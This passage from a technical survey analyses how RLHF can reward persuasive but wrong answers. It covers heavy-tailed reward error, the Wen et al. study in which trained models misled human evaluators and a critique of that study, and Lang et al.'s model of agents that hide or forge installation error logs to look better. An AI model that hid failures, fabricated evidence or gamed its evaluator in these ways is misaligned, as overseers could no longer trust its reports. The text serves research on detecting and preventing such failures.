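| 300 | 0.639 | 6% | 94% | 0.43 |

The covariance is positive until b reaches about 29. By then the second answer has almost disappeared, and the reward ranks the remaining two, the best answer and the rare one, in the wrong order. Average acceptability falls below its starting value at about b = 121 and tends to 0.4. This decline can't be detected from the reward, which rises throughout. Between b = 30 and b = 300, the reward gains only 0.02 while acceptability halves.

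Making the rare answer rarer delays the fall in acceptability but doesn't prevent it. If the answer's starting probability were 0.02% instead of 2%, acceptability would fall below its starting value at about b = 351. Making the answer a hundred times rarer delays this point by only 230 units of b, because b appears in an exponent.

The higher a rare answer scores, the sooner it dominates as b increases. Consider an example that Shapira and colleagues use for sycophancy, with the roles changed. Suppose that half of the starting answers are correct and all score 1. The wrong answers score 0, except for 1% of them that score 3. The average score is then 1 for correct answers and 0.03 for wrong ones. Correctness rises from 50% to 71% at b = 1.3, returns to 50% at b = 2.25 and then falls towards zero. The wrong answers that score 3 cause this fall, but a sample of 200 starting answers would contain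 only one of them on average.

### Light and heavy tails

When there are very many possible answers, there may be no single most persuasive one, only increasingly persuasive ones that are increasingly rare. The result of optimizing for approval then depends on how quickly answers become rarer as persuasiveness increases.

Consider choosing the highest-scoring of n answers. A fraction f of them is correct, persuasiveness has the same distribution for correct and wrong answers, and correct answers score D higher. If the winner has score t, the odds that it is correct are

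f/(1 − f) · g(t − D)/g(t),

where g is the probability density of persuasiveness. A correct answer needs a persuasiveness of only t − D to reach the score, while a wrong one needs the full t. The result depends on how much rarer t is than t − D.

Suppose f = 0.1, D = 1, and persuasiveness follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of densities is then e^(t − 0.5), which grows without limit. With 200 draws, the winner typically scores about 3, and an answer with that score is correct 58% of the time. With 200,000 draws, it typically scores about 5 and is correct 91% of the time. As n grows, the chance that the winner is correct tends to 1, because very persuasive answers are so rare that the 1-point advantage of correct answers determines which kind wins.

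With an exponential distribution of scale 1, the ratio is e^D at every score above D. Rarity grows at a constant rate, so searching further gives correct answers no additional edge. The chance that the winner is correct tends to

f · e^D / (f · e^D + 1 − f),

which is 0.23 here. Selection roughly doubles correctness from 10% and then gets no further, however many answers the system draws.

In a power-law distribution, extreme values are much more common. Suppose that persuasiveness exceeds t with probability 1/t². With 5 draws, the typical winning score is about 3, and an answer with that score is correct 27% of the time. With 70 draws, the typical winning score is 10, and an answer with that score is correct 13% of the time. With 7,000 draws, the typical winning score is 100, and an answer with that score is correct 10% of the time, the same as an answer picked at random. This is because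 the head start of 1 that correct answers get barely changes their chance of scoring 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a similar division for training with a KL penalty. If the error in the reward has light tails, optimal policies reach arbitrarily high true value as the penalty weakens. If the error has heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but no more true value than the starting policy.

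The penalty grows with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, and it fails in the heavy-tailed case because only heavy tails let the score grow much faster than that. Moving a share ε of the probability onto answers that score above t adds at most ε · log(1/P) to the KL divergence, where P is the starting probability of such an answer. Under the power law, answers that score above a million have P = 10⁻¹². Moving one thousandth of the probability onto them adds at most 0.028 to the KL divergence, raises the average score by at least about 1,000, and changes correctness by at most 0.1 percentage points. Under the exponential distribution, equally rare answers score only about 28, so the same move raises the average score by about 0.03 and adds about as much to the KL divergence.

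Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in actual reward models. Their results were consistent with light tails, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ. If the evaluator's approval is a probability, it has no heavy tail because it cannot exceed 1, so the danger applies mainly to scores without an upper limit.

Light tails are reassuring only if persuasiveness is independent of correctness. If wrong answers vary a little more in persuasiveness than correct ones, the Gaussian result reverses. For example, if the standard deviation is 1.2 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones, a winner that scores 3 is correct 29% of the time, one that scores 5 is correct 21% of the time, and one that scores 8 is correct 1% of the time. Such a difference is plausible because a wrong answer can include invented evidence.

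### What a known correlation guarantees

All these failures start from a reward that tracks correctness well on the starting policy's answers. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose bound on the loss appeared earlier, call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under the starting policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending with less true reward than the starting policy had. Falling short of the best possible policy doesn't count as reward hacking, so the Gans example qualifies only when b exceeds 121.

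Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst case over all true rewards with the same correlation. Let g be the policy's gain in approval, measured in standard deviations of approval under π₀. The gain in true reward, in standard deviations of true reward, is then at least

r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The first term is the gain that the correlation predicts. The second allows for the part of the true reward that approval does not explain, and grows as the policy moves away from π₀. Policies may use only answers that π₀ could give, because a correlation under π₀ does not limit the value of other answers.

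In the Gans example, r is 0.88. At b = 30, g is 0.96 and χ² is 0.95, so the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.76 standard deviations. At b = 300, g is only 1.24 but χ² is 43, so the bound allows a loss of up to 2.01. Both figures equal the actual changes, because with only three answers, the shape of the unexplained part of acceptability is fixed and only its sign can vary. The bound is also exact for the set of a hundred answers, at 0.816. With many kinds of answer it can be much too pessimistic, because it assumes that everything approval fails to explain lowers the policy's acceptability.

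With r = 0.9 and a gain in approval of one standard deviation, the guarantee requires χ² to stay below 5.3. A policy that always gives one particular answer meets that limit only if π₀ already gave the answer at least 16% of the time. A good correlation therefore justifies modest shifts among common answers but gives little assurance about answers that were rare under π₀. Liu and colleagues also trained policies to maximize this worst case directly. In five simulated environments, those policies had better worst-case returns than policies from Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

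### Low average error in the reward model

So far we have assumed that the reward model reproduces the evaluator's approval perfectly. In practice, the reward model's own errors can produce the rare high score. In a summary of work they presented at the ICML conference, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) asked when a small average error in the reward model on the training data guarantees that the optimized policy is good. They measure the error as a fraction of the true reward's range, and the policy by its regret, which is the share of the possible range of performance that it fails to achieve.

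Suppose training stops when a reward model's average error is below 1%, and some bad policy gives only answers that together make up less than 1% of the training data. The reward model could give those answers the highest score and be perfect on all others. Its average error would still be below 1%, but the policy that maximizes its score would be the bad one. The summary gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A developer might collect thousands of harmful answers marked as bad without including any in that style.

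Collecting different data may not help. If there are a hundred bad styles with no answers in common, then in any dataset at least one of them makes up no more than 1% of the answers. Fluri and colleagues proved that in such cases no training data distribution is safe at that level of error. A KL penalty, or another penalty for moving away from the original model, doesn't remove the problem in general, because the reward model can overrate the rare answers by enough to outweigh the penalty.

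They also proved that if every possible answer has some probability in the data, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But the error can be at most 0.71 times the probability of the rarest answer times the acceptable regret. If the rarest answer appears once in a million examples and the acceptable regret is 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007. This limit could be loosened by at most a factor of √2.

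These worst-case proofs show that a reward model can fit the data and still have a disastrous optimum, but they don't establish how often ordinary training would produce such a model. The summary acknowledges that neural networks usually generalize better than worst-case theory suggests.

### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Other errors have no effect on training, and a few speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how training by gradient steps moves probability between answers. In their simplest case, the log-weight of an answer y in the policy changes at the rate

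π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

Answers that score below the current average lose weight. When the average is 0.5, whether the evaluator gives a bad answer 0.1 or 0.2 therefore makes little difference. Either score reduces the answer's weight, and continues to do so because the average only rises during training.

Because of the factor π(y), errors on very improbable answers also do little harm at first. Shang and colleagues proved that training on the flawed reward stays close to training on the true one for a given length of time if the misjudged answers start out with a low enough probability. That probability threshold shrinks exponentially with the training time. In the Gans example, the rare answer likewise does almost no damage early on but eventually ruins the policy, so an error that is harmless in the planned training run can still do harm in a longer one.

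An evaluator's errors can help training when answers can be partly correct. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a starting probability of 1%, a mediocre answer is worth 0.5 and has a starting probability of 30%, and the rest are worth nothing. The average reward is 0.16, so the log-weight of the best answer grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084, and that of the mediocre answer at 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102, about twelve times faster. Accurate rewards therefore drive the policy towards the mediocre answer first, and training can stall there for arbitrarily long. If the evaluator wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, its weight starts to fall and the best answer becomes dominant sooner.

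The proofs cover a single question, a simplified policy and exact gradients. The same paper's experiments with language models showed that giving credit for partly correct answers can hurt when the model produces them much more often than fully correct ones. The paper also introduces versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by the harm it is expected to do. These usually predicted the result of RLHF better than plain ranking accuracy, but the correlation was weak in some cases.

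### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

The theory allows the discrimination index to shrink as the policy changes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with human evaluators, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading task, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argues for its choice. In APPS, the model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes all the available tests, 34 on average.

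The trained models had about 7 billion parameters. The reading task used two reward models, one that predicted people's judgments of answers to reading questions and one that predicted general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. In the programming task, models were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 recruited readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

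| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The paper's summary gives the increase in the false positive rate as 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming, but these are percentage points. The relative increases are 59% and 62%. To keep the comparison fair, the rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

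Lack of effort by the evaluators does not explain the rise, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Their comments and the answers suggest that the rise came from changes in what the models wrote. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the tests that the evaluators made up. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

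In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later reviewed the code and found serious problems with the training setup. They report that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases it lacked enough information to determine the answer. In their reproduction, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions.

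In the persuasive-advantage condition, D is close to zero for a reward model that cannot see the passage, so persuasiveness is almost all it can reward. A policy that cannot see the relevant text also has no way to become more correct. According to the review, the original team defended the limited information as part of the design, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story. The people in the final study did have the passage, so the rise in their false positive rate shows that persuasion learned from a weak reward can also work on better-informed evaluators. The rise is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training teaches such persuasion.

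Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They switched to a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, the opposite of the original result. When they kept their other changes but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the model being trained, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing information explains most of the lost accuracy, but another change must have contributed to the difference in reward hacking. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the corrected model's wrong answers are also more convincing.

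Evidence from other tasks suggests that RLHF can make answers more persuasive and less careful. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These are measures of style and support, and a response can contain such language and still reach the right conclusion. Paltering is the hardest of the four for an evaluator to detect, because checking each statement separately would not reveal it.

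## Evaluators who do not see the outcome

An evaluator who is never swayed by style can still misjudge events they did not see. When an AI agent edits a database or installs software, the person rating its work often sees only a summary or a log. Lang and colleagues modeled this situation with an evaluator who knows that some events are hidden and makes a reasonable guess about them.

### What comparisons reveal when nothing is hidden

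In the model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. The system sees the current state and chooses an action, which determines how likely each next state is. A run of the system is a sequence of states, written τ. Each state has a reward, and the rewards in a sequence add up to its return, G(τ). The true value of a policy, J, is the average return of the sequences it produces. The return serves the same purpose here as correctness did for single answers.

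Suppose first that the evaluator sees everything and chooses between two sequences by the Bradley-Terry formula, with their returns as the scores. The evaluator then usually prefers the sequence with the higher return. Researchers call this noisy, or Boltzmann, rationality.

The choice probabilities then determine the return of every sequence up to an added constant, a result Lang and colleagues take from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). This follows because each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, so comparing every sequence with the same fixed sequence gives all the returns relative to that one.

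The comparisons may not determine the reward of each state, because different state rewards can add up to the same returns. With enough comparisons, training still has the right objective, because J depends only on the returns, and adding a constant to all of them does not change the ranking of policies.

### What training learns from a partial view

Now suppose that the evaluator sees only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log. Let O(τ) be everything it sees of the sequence τ. Several sequences may look the same, so the evaluator has a belief B(τ′|O(τ)), the probability it gives to τ′ having happened when it sees O(τ). It judges what it sees by the average return under this belief:

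G_obs(τ) = sum over τ′ of B(τ′|O(τ)) · G(τ′).

This is the observed return, and the evaluator's choices now follow the Bradley-Terry formula with G_obs in place of G.

Standard training fits scores to these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Working back from the choice probabilities now gives differences in G_obs. **The trained policy therefore maximizes J_obs, the average observed return, instead of J.** Lang and colleagues proved this for the case where a given state always produces the same observation, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a more general framework. Direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it learns from the same choices.

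J and J_obs are both weighted averages of true returns. J weights each sequence by how often it happens, and J_obs weights it by how much the evaluator believes it happened. A policy can raise J_obs by making good outcomes more common or by making the evaluator believe more often that they happened.

### How a worse policy can look better

For a single sequence, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. At least one of the two is always zero, so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over the sequences that a policy π produces gives

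J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures, both relative to a truly optimal policy π*:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its Ē⁺ and its J_obs are both higher than those of π*.
- A policy shows overjustification if its Ē⁻ and its J are both lower than those of π*.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because it makes the house look cleaner than it is. A child who keeps carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents notice is overjustifying. The parents learn that the child is cleaning, but the cleaning takes longer and interrupts their television.

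Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues connects these failures to training. It applies when observations are deterministic, the policy π* is truly optimal but does not maximize J_obs, and the policy π_obs maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal. Under these conditions, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

In the proof, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other policy, so its gap J_obs − J is larger. This gap equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so it can be larger only if Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower. If Ē⁺ is higher, π_obs meets both conditions for deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If Ē⁻ is lower, π_obs meets both conditions for overjustification, because its J is also lower.

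Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the point as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error shifts in its favor by at least as much as the true value falls. If the policy is worse by 2, the error must shift by 2 or more.

The theorem describes the form that any failure of training must take, but not whether training will fail or how severe the failure would be. When each answer is either right or wrong and the evaluator either approves or rejects it, Ē⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and Ē⁻ is the share that are correct but rejected. If approval rises while correctness stays the same, wrong approvals must become more common or wrong rejections rarer. In the human study by Wen and colleagues, approval rose, correctness barely changed and the false positive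 rate went up.

Deceptive inflation does not require an intention to deceive. In the interview with Filan, Emmons says trial and error is enough if it leads the system to behavior that gives people worse beliefs and earns a higher reward. The label depends on what the system does, how the evaluator forms beliefs, and the comparison with π*. A system that does nothing leaves people ignorant of the names in a phone book, but that is not deceptive inflation if nobody needs the names.

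### How much suspicion makes hiding an error unprofitable

Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its chips. The evaluator sees only the log. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can run the installation with an option that discards error messages, so that the log shows a success but not a failure. The evaluator would deduct a further r for this concealment if it knew.

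A log that mentions the drivers but not CUDA has two possible explanations. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let h, the evaluator's suspicion, be the probability it gives to the hidden failure. The bare log then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r), while a visible failure looks worth −4, which is correct. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it when

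h < 5/(5 + r).

At r = 1, hiding errors is advantageous unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a bare log conceals a failure. At r = 5 the threshold is 50%, and at r = 20 it is 20%. The chance that the installation succeeds does not affect the threshold, because hiding errors changes the log only after a failure.

That chance does affect which policy is truly best. The table uses r = 1.

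| Chance of success | Policy | True value J | J_obs at h = 50% | J_obs at h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Try, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try, show errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| 10% | Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

When the task has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to attempt it and show any errors. If the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, training instead produces a policy that hides errors. This policy looks 1.0 better than the best policy but is 0.5 worse, so the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, which is called deceptive inflation. If suspicion is 90%, training produces the best policy.

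When a further attempt has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But at 90% suspicion, stopping looks so much like hiding a failure that training favors a visible attempt, which will probably fail but proves that the agent hid nothing. This overjustification reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but lowers the true value by 3.5.

Making the evaluator less suspicious doesn't help, because training then favors a hidden attempt. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because a hidden attempt leaves the same bare log as stopping if it fails and shows a success if it works. It therefore looks better than stopping whenever success is possible.

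### When needless reporting pays

In Lang and colleagues' second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, an installation produces an error message if it fails and no message if it succeeds. A verbose option also reports successes, in a long printout that lowers the evaluator's reward by r. Installing NumPy successfully adds 5 to the reward, and a failure subtracts 1.

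A bare log may now mean that the agent installed NumPy quietly or that it never tried. Let t, the evaluator's trust, be the probability it gives to a quiet success. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the policies have these values, counted from the point where Python is in place:

| Policy | True value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2.0 | 2.5t − 0.5 |
| Install with the verbose option | 1.5 | 1.5 |
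| Do not install NumPy | 0 | 5t |

If t is above 0.3, training produces an agent that does not install NumPy. If t is below 0.3, it produces one that installs NumPy verbosely, which is overjustification. It never produces the quiet installation, which is the best policy, because doing nothing always leaves the bare log while a quiet installation risks a visible error. Both failures can occur together. At t = 0.9, the evaluator overestimates an agent that skips NumPy by 4.5, and the agent also avoids the small underestimation that would have followed quiet successes.

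In this example, an evaluator loses less by being too suspicious than by being too trusting. A suspicious evaluator gets NumPy half the time along with an unwanted printout and loses 0.5 compared with the best policy, while a trusting evaluator never gets NumPy and loses 2.

Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds by simulation. They computed an artificial evaluator's choice probabilities, fitted a reward to each state and found the policy that maximized total reward. The CUDA results matched the formula exactly. In the NumPy example, four settings produced verbose logging where the formula predicted no installation. The fitting method may explain this, since no set of state rewards can exactly reproduce the observed return in that example. The simulations involved no people or language models, so they test the algebra rather than how real evaluators read logs.

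### When J_obs leads to the right policy

J_obs equals J if the evaluator can distinguish all the sequences that differ in return. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, but the return is 11 either way, so the evaluator doesn't need to tell the two cases apart.

The two also agree if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons as an ideal Bayesian. In Lang and colleagues' proof, the evaluator rates each log at the true average return of the runs that produce it, so the average rating over all logs is the policy's average return. For example, if the evaluator knows that an agent always tries and hides errors, it knows that a bare log means a hidden failure. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, it rates half the runs at 11 and half at −5. The average is 3.0, the policy's true value, so hiding errors no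 longer inflates the rating.

This requires a different belief for every policy that might come up in training. Updating the belief between rounds of training isn't enough. Suppose that success has a 10% chance and the agent always stops after the drivers, which is the best policy. The evaluator learns that a bare log is harmless, so h = 0. A hidden attempt now looks worth 2 and stopping looks worth 1, so training moves the agent to hidden attempts. The evaluator discovers this and sets h = 1. Visible attempts now look best, at −2.5 compared with −3.4 for hidden ones and −5 for stopping. The agent then produces no more bare logs, so nothing corrects the evaluator's suspicion of them. The agent keeps making visible attempts worth −2.5, although stopping would be worth 1.

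J_obs can misjudge the value of many policies and still rank the best one first. When the chance of success is 50% and suspicion is 90%, the evaluator overrates hidden attempts by 0.3 and underrates stopping by 5.4, but still correctly ranks visible attempts first.

**Judging the chosen policy accurately is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing the best one.** Lang and colleagues show this with four outcomes, a, b, c and d. The evaluator cannot tell a from b or c from d, and considers both members of a pair equally likely. Suppose a is worth 10, b is worth −100 and c is worth 8, and an attempt at d ends in b 10% of the time. The evaluator rates a at −45, the average of a and b, so training chooses c, although a is better.

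The value of d determines how accurately the evaluator judges c. If d is worth 6, c looks worth 7 and the evaluator underrates it. If d is worth 12, c looks worth 10 and the evaluator overrates it. If d is worth 8, the evaluator judges c correctly, but training still selects c over a, which is better.

The evaluator can also misjudge the value of the best policy without doing harm. Suppose instead that a, b, c and d are worth 10, 8, 6 and 0, and that an attempt at a ends in d half the time. Aiming for a is worth 5 on average, so b is the best choice. The evaluator overrates b at 9, but training still chooses it.

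### Why silence doesn't always count as bad news

In a more hopeful result from economic theory, Grossman and Milgrom independently found conditions in 1981 under which a party that wants to look good will disclose everything it knows. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) outlines the argument. Suppose that a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the seller can prove it, and the buyer pays the quality she expects. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would pay 0.5, so sellers with better products would prove their quality. Silence would then mean a quality below 0.5, and the buyer would pay a silent seller only 0.25. Sellers above 0.25 would then prove their quality too, and so on until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain from disclosure.

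The result depends on the buyer treating silence as bad news. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) calls a receiver maximally skeptical if it assumes the worst that a message allows. In the CUDA example this means h = 1, which is enough to make the agent show its errors when success has a 50% chance. But buyers in the economic model adjust their beliefs to how sellers behave, while Lang and colleagues' evaluator has a fixed belief that may be too trusting.

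The theory assumes that everyone knows the sender has information to disclose, but this assumption fails when success has a 10% chance. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Dye (1985) with showing that disclosure is incomplete when a silent sender may simply have nothing to disclose. *With a Grain of Salt* (2023) explains that in Dye's framework, a manager who knows nothing cannot credibly prove it. An agent that stopped after the drivers has the same difficulty. No log entry can show that it didn't try to install CUDA, so a skeptical evaluator penalizes it for doing the right thing.

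The NumPy example violates the assumption that disclosure is free, because the verbose printout has a cost. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure fails only if the cost outweighs the benefit. Similarly, the verbose option in the NumPy example is worthwhile when trust is below 0.3 at r = 1 and below 0.2 at r = 2, but it isn't worthwhile at any level of trust at r = 4. Emmons points out in the interview that the sender bears the cost in economic models of costly signaling, whereas here the person who has to read the log bears it.

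Full disclosure also depends on the receiver responding to small differences. Suppose a buyer can buy only the product alone, the product with an add-on, or nothing. She wants the add-on only if she expects a quality of at least 0.75, and the seller profits only from selling the add-on. Shishkin and colleagues show that the seller can then reveal that quality is above 0.5 and nothing more. The average quality above 0.5 is 0.75, so the buyer takes the add-on. Half of all products sell with it, compared with a quarter under full disclosure. Full disclosure is still a possible outcome, but no longer the only one. The evaluator in the installation examples responds to small differences, but an evaluator that only approves or rejects does not.

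### How much depends on the model's assumptions

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people do not form beliefs about entire sequences of states or calculate expected returns. At best, people form expectations about a few features that matter to them. Lang and colleagues also regard noisy rationality as an optimistic assumption, since real evaluators are likely to make further mistakes.

Changing how the evaluator chooses would not always help. In another of the paper's examples, outcomes b and c look the same to the evaluator, a looks different, and an attempt at c sometimes ends in a. Suppose c is worth 10, a is worth 2, b is worth 0, and the attempt at c fails 10% of the time. Aiming for c is then worth 9.2, which makes it the best action. But b and c get the same score however the evaluator chooses, because they look the same. If that score is higher than a's, training favors b, which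 never ends in a. If it is lower, training favors a. If the scores are equal, all three actions score the same. So no rule for comparing what the evaluator sees can make training favor c.

Another assumption of the model is that observations depend only on the state of the world, so the system cannot fabricate them. The agent in the CUDA example can hide a message but cannot forge one. Lang and colleagues mention a system that manages someone's money and reports gains that don't exist, but they leave such cases out of their analysis.

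Forgery would make the CUDA example much worse. Suppose the agent can print a false success message after a failure, the evaluator would deduct 1 for this if it knew, and the evaluator believes a fraction f of success messages are false. The evaluator then values a success message at 11 − 16f and an admitted failure at −4. The agent scores higher by lying about a failure unless f is above 94%, and at that point the evaluator rates a real success no higher than an admitted failure. The disclosure argument also fails, because a success message no longer proves that the agent succeeded.

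The theorem's reasoning still applies when observations depend on the system's actions as well as on states, as Li and colleagues allow. Their inequality follows from comparing J_obs with J, regardless of how the observations arise. But this dependence gives the system more ways to create a favorable error. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies one of them, in which an assistant takes an action that leaves a person with less information about the state than another available action would.

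The return in Lang and colleagues' model covers only what happens during the run. *RLHS* (2025) points out that this leaves out what a user does after the interaction and how well it turns out for them. Someone who saw everything an assistant did could still approve advice they later regret following.

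## Ways to make up for what the evaluator does not see

A developer who cannot show the evaluator everything can still correct for some of what is missing. Depending on the correction, this also assumes that the developer knows what the evaluator believes, knows where the feedback is unreliable, can wait for the outcome, or can check the answer against something the system did not write.

### Working back from the evaluator's beliefs

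Standard training assumes that the evaluator's judgment applies to what the system did. A developer who knows what the evaluator thought had happened can apply the judgment to that instead. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* illustrates this with a simulated robot hand. People watching a video sometimes believed that the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows that they believed this can treat their approval as evidence that they like grasping.

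Lang and colleagues work out how much of the true objective this can recover. They arrange the evaluator's beliefs in a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible run. Multiplying B by G, the list of true returns, gives the value the evaluator puts on each observation. A second matrix, Γ, adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of each run.

Two sets then matter. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves all the evaluator's values as they were. The image of Γ, written im Γ, contains every list of returns that some choice of state rewards can produce. Theorem 5.2 says that a list of returns G̃ fits the feedback exactly when

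G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both sets. **This overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, is the ambiguity**, and it remains even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of B. If the overlap contains only zero, the developer can recover the true objective in spite of what the evaluator missed.

Suppose an agent has two jobs and never does the second without the first. The log records only the first, and the evaluator thinks the second is as likely as not to have followed. The belief matrix is:

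| | Both done | Only the first done | Neither done |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job logged | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Nothing logged | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 0), so raising the value of "both done" and lowering that of "only the first done" by the same amount does not change what the evaluator reports.

Suppose an undone job is worth 0 and the evaluator values a logged first job at 6. If the jobs are unrelated, they might be worth 5 and 2, so that doing both returns 7, doing only the first returns 5, and doing neither returns 0. The agent should then do both. But the jobs might instead be worth 7 and −2, which changes the returns to 5, 7 and 0, and the agent should then skip the second job. The agent cannot tell from any amount of this feedback which case it is in.

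Now suppose the developer knows that the two jobs are of the same kind and worth the same amount, v. The returns are 2v, v and 0, so the logged job looks worth 1.5v, and v must be 4. This removes the ambiguity, because only v = 0 gives returns of the form (k, −k, 0). The developer now knows more about how the evaluator's values are related, although the evaluator sees no more than before.

Random noise in what the evaluator sees can leave the same kind of gap. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, three outcomes each produce one of three signals, with these probabilities:

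| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Outcome 2 | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| Outcome 3 | ⅜ | ⅜ | ¼ |

The rows all differ, so repeated looks at the same outcome would eventually identify it. But the third row is the average of the other two. If the evaluator starts out thinking the outcomes equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, adding 1 to the values of the first two outcomes and subtracting 2 from the value of the third doesn't change any judgment it makes after a single look.

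### What this recovers in the installation examples

The CUDA example from the previous section remains ambiguous because the log of a success doesn't show whether the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers suppression and no suppression equally likely, the feedback shows only that the two kinds of success have an average value of 11. Values of 12 with suppression and 10 without it fit the feedback as well as 11 for each. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for concealment, the values of 12 and 10 would make hiding errors appear to be worth 3.5 and showing them 3.0, the reverse of the true values.

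The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The evaluator correctly reads the log when an agent does nothing, and also when it tries to install NumPy before Python and visibly fails. Comparing the two shows that a visible failure is worth 1 less than doing nothing. Stopping after installing Python is therefore worth 1 more than installing Python and then visibly failing. The only remaining unknown is the value of a quiet installation, which follows from the value the evaluator assigns to the bare log and how much the evaluator trusts that log.

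Lang and colleagues tested both examples with an artificial evaluator whose exact beliefs were available to the training method. The table gives each policy's true value in brackets. The NumPy rows use an assumed 50% chance of success.

| Example | Standard training | Training with known beliefs | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors (3.0) | Hides errors (3.0) | 3.5 |
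| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Visible attempt (−2.5) | Stops after the drivers (1.0) | 1.0 |
| NumPy, 90% trust | Skips NumPy (0) | Installs quietly (2.0) | 2.0 |
| NumPy, 10% trust | Installs verbosely (1.5) | Installs quietly (2.0) | 2.0 |

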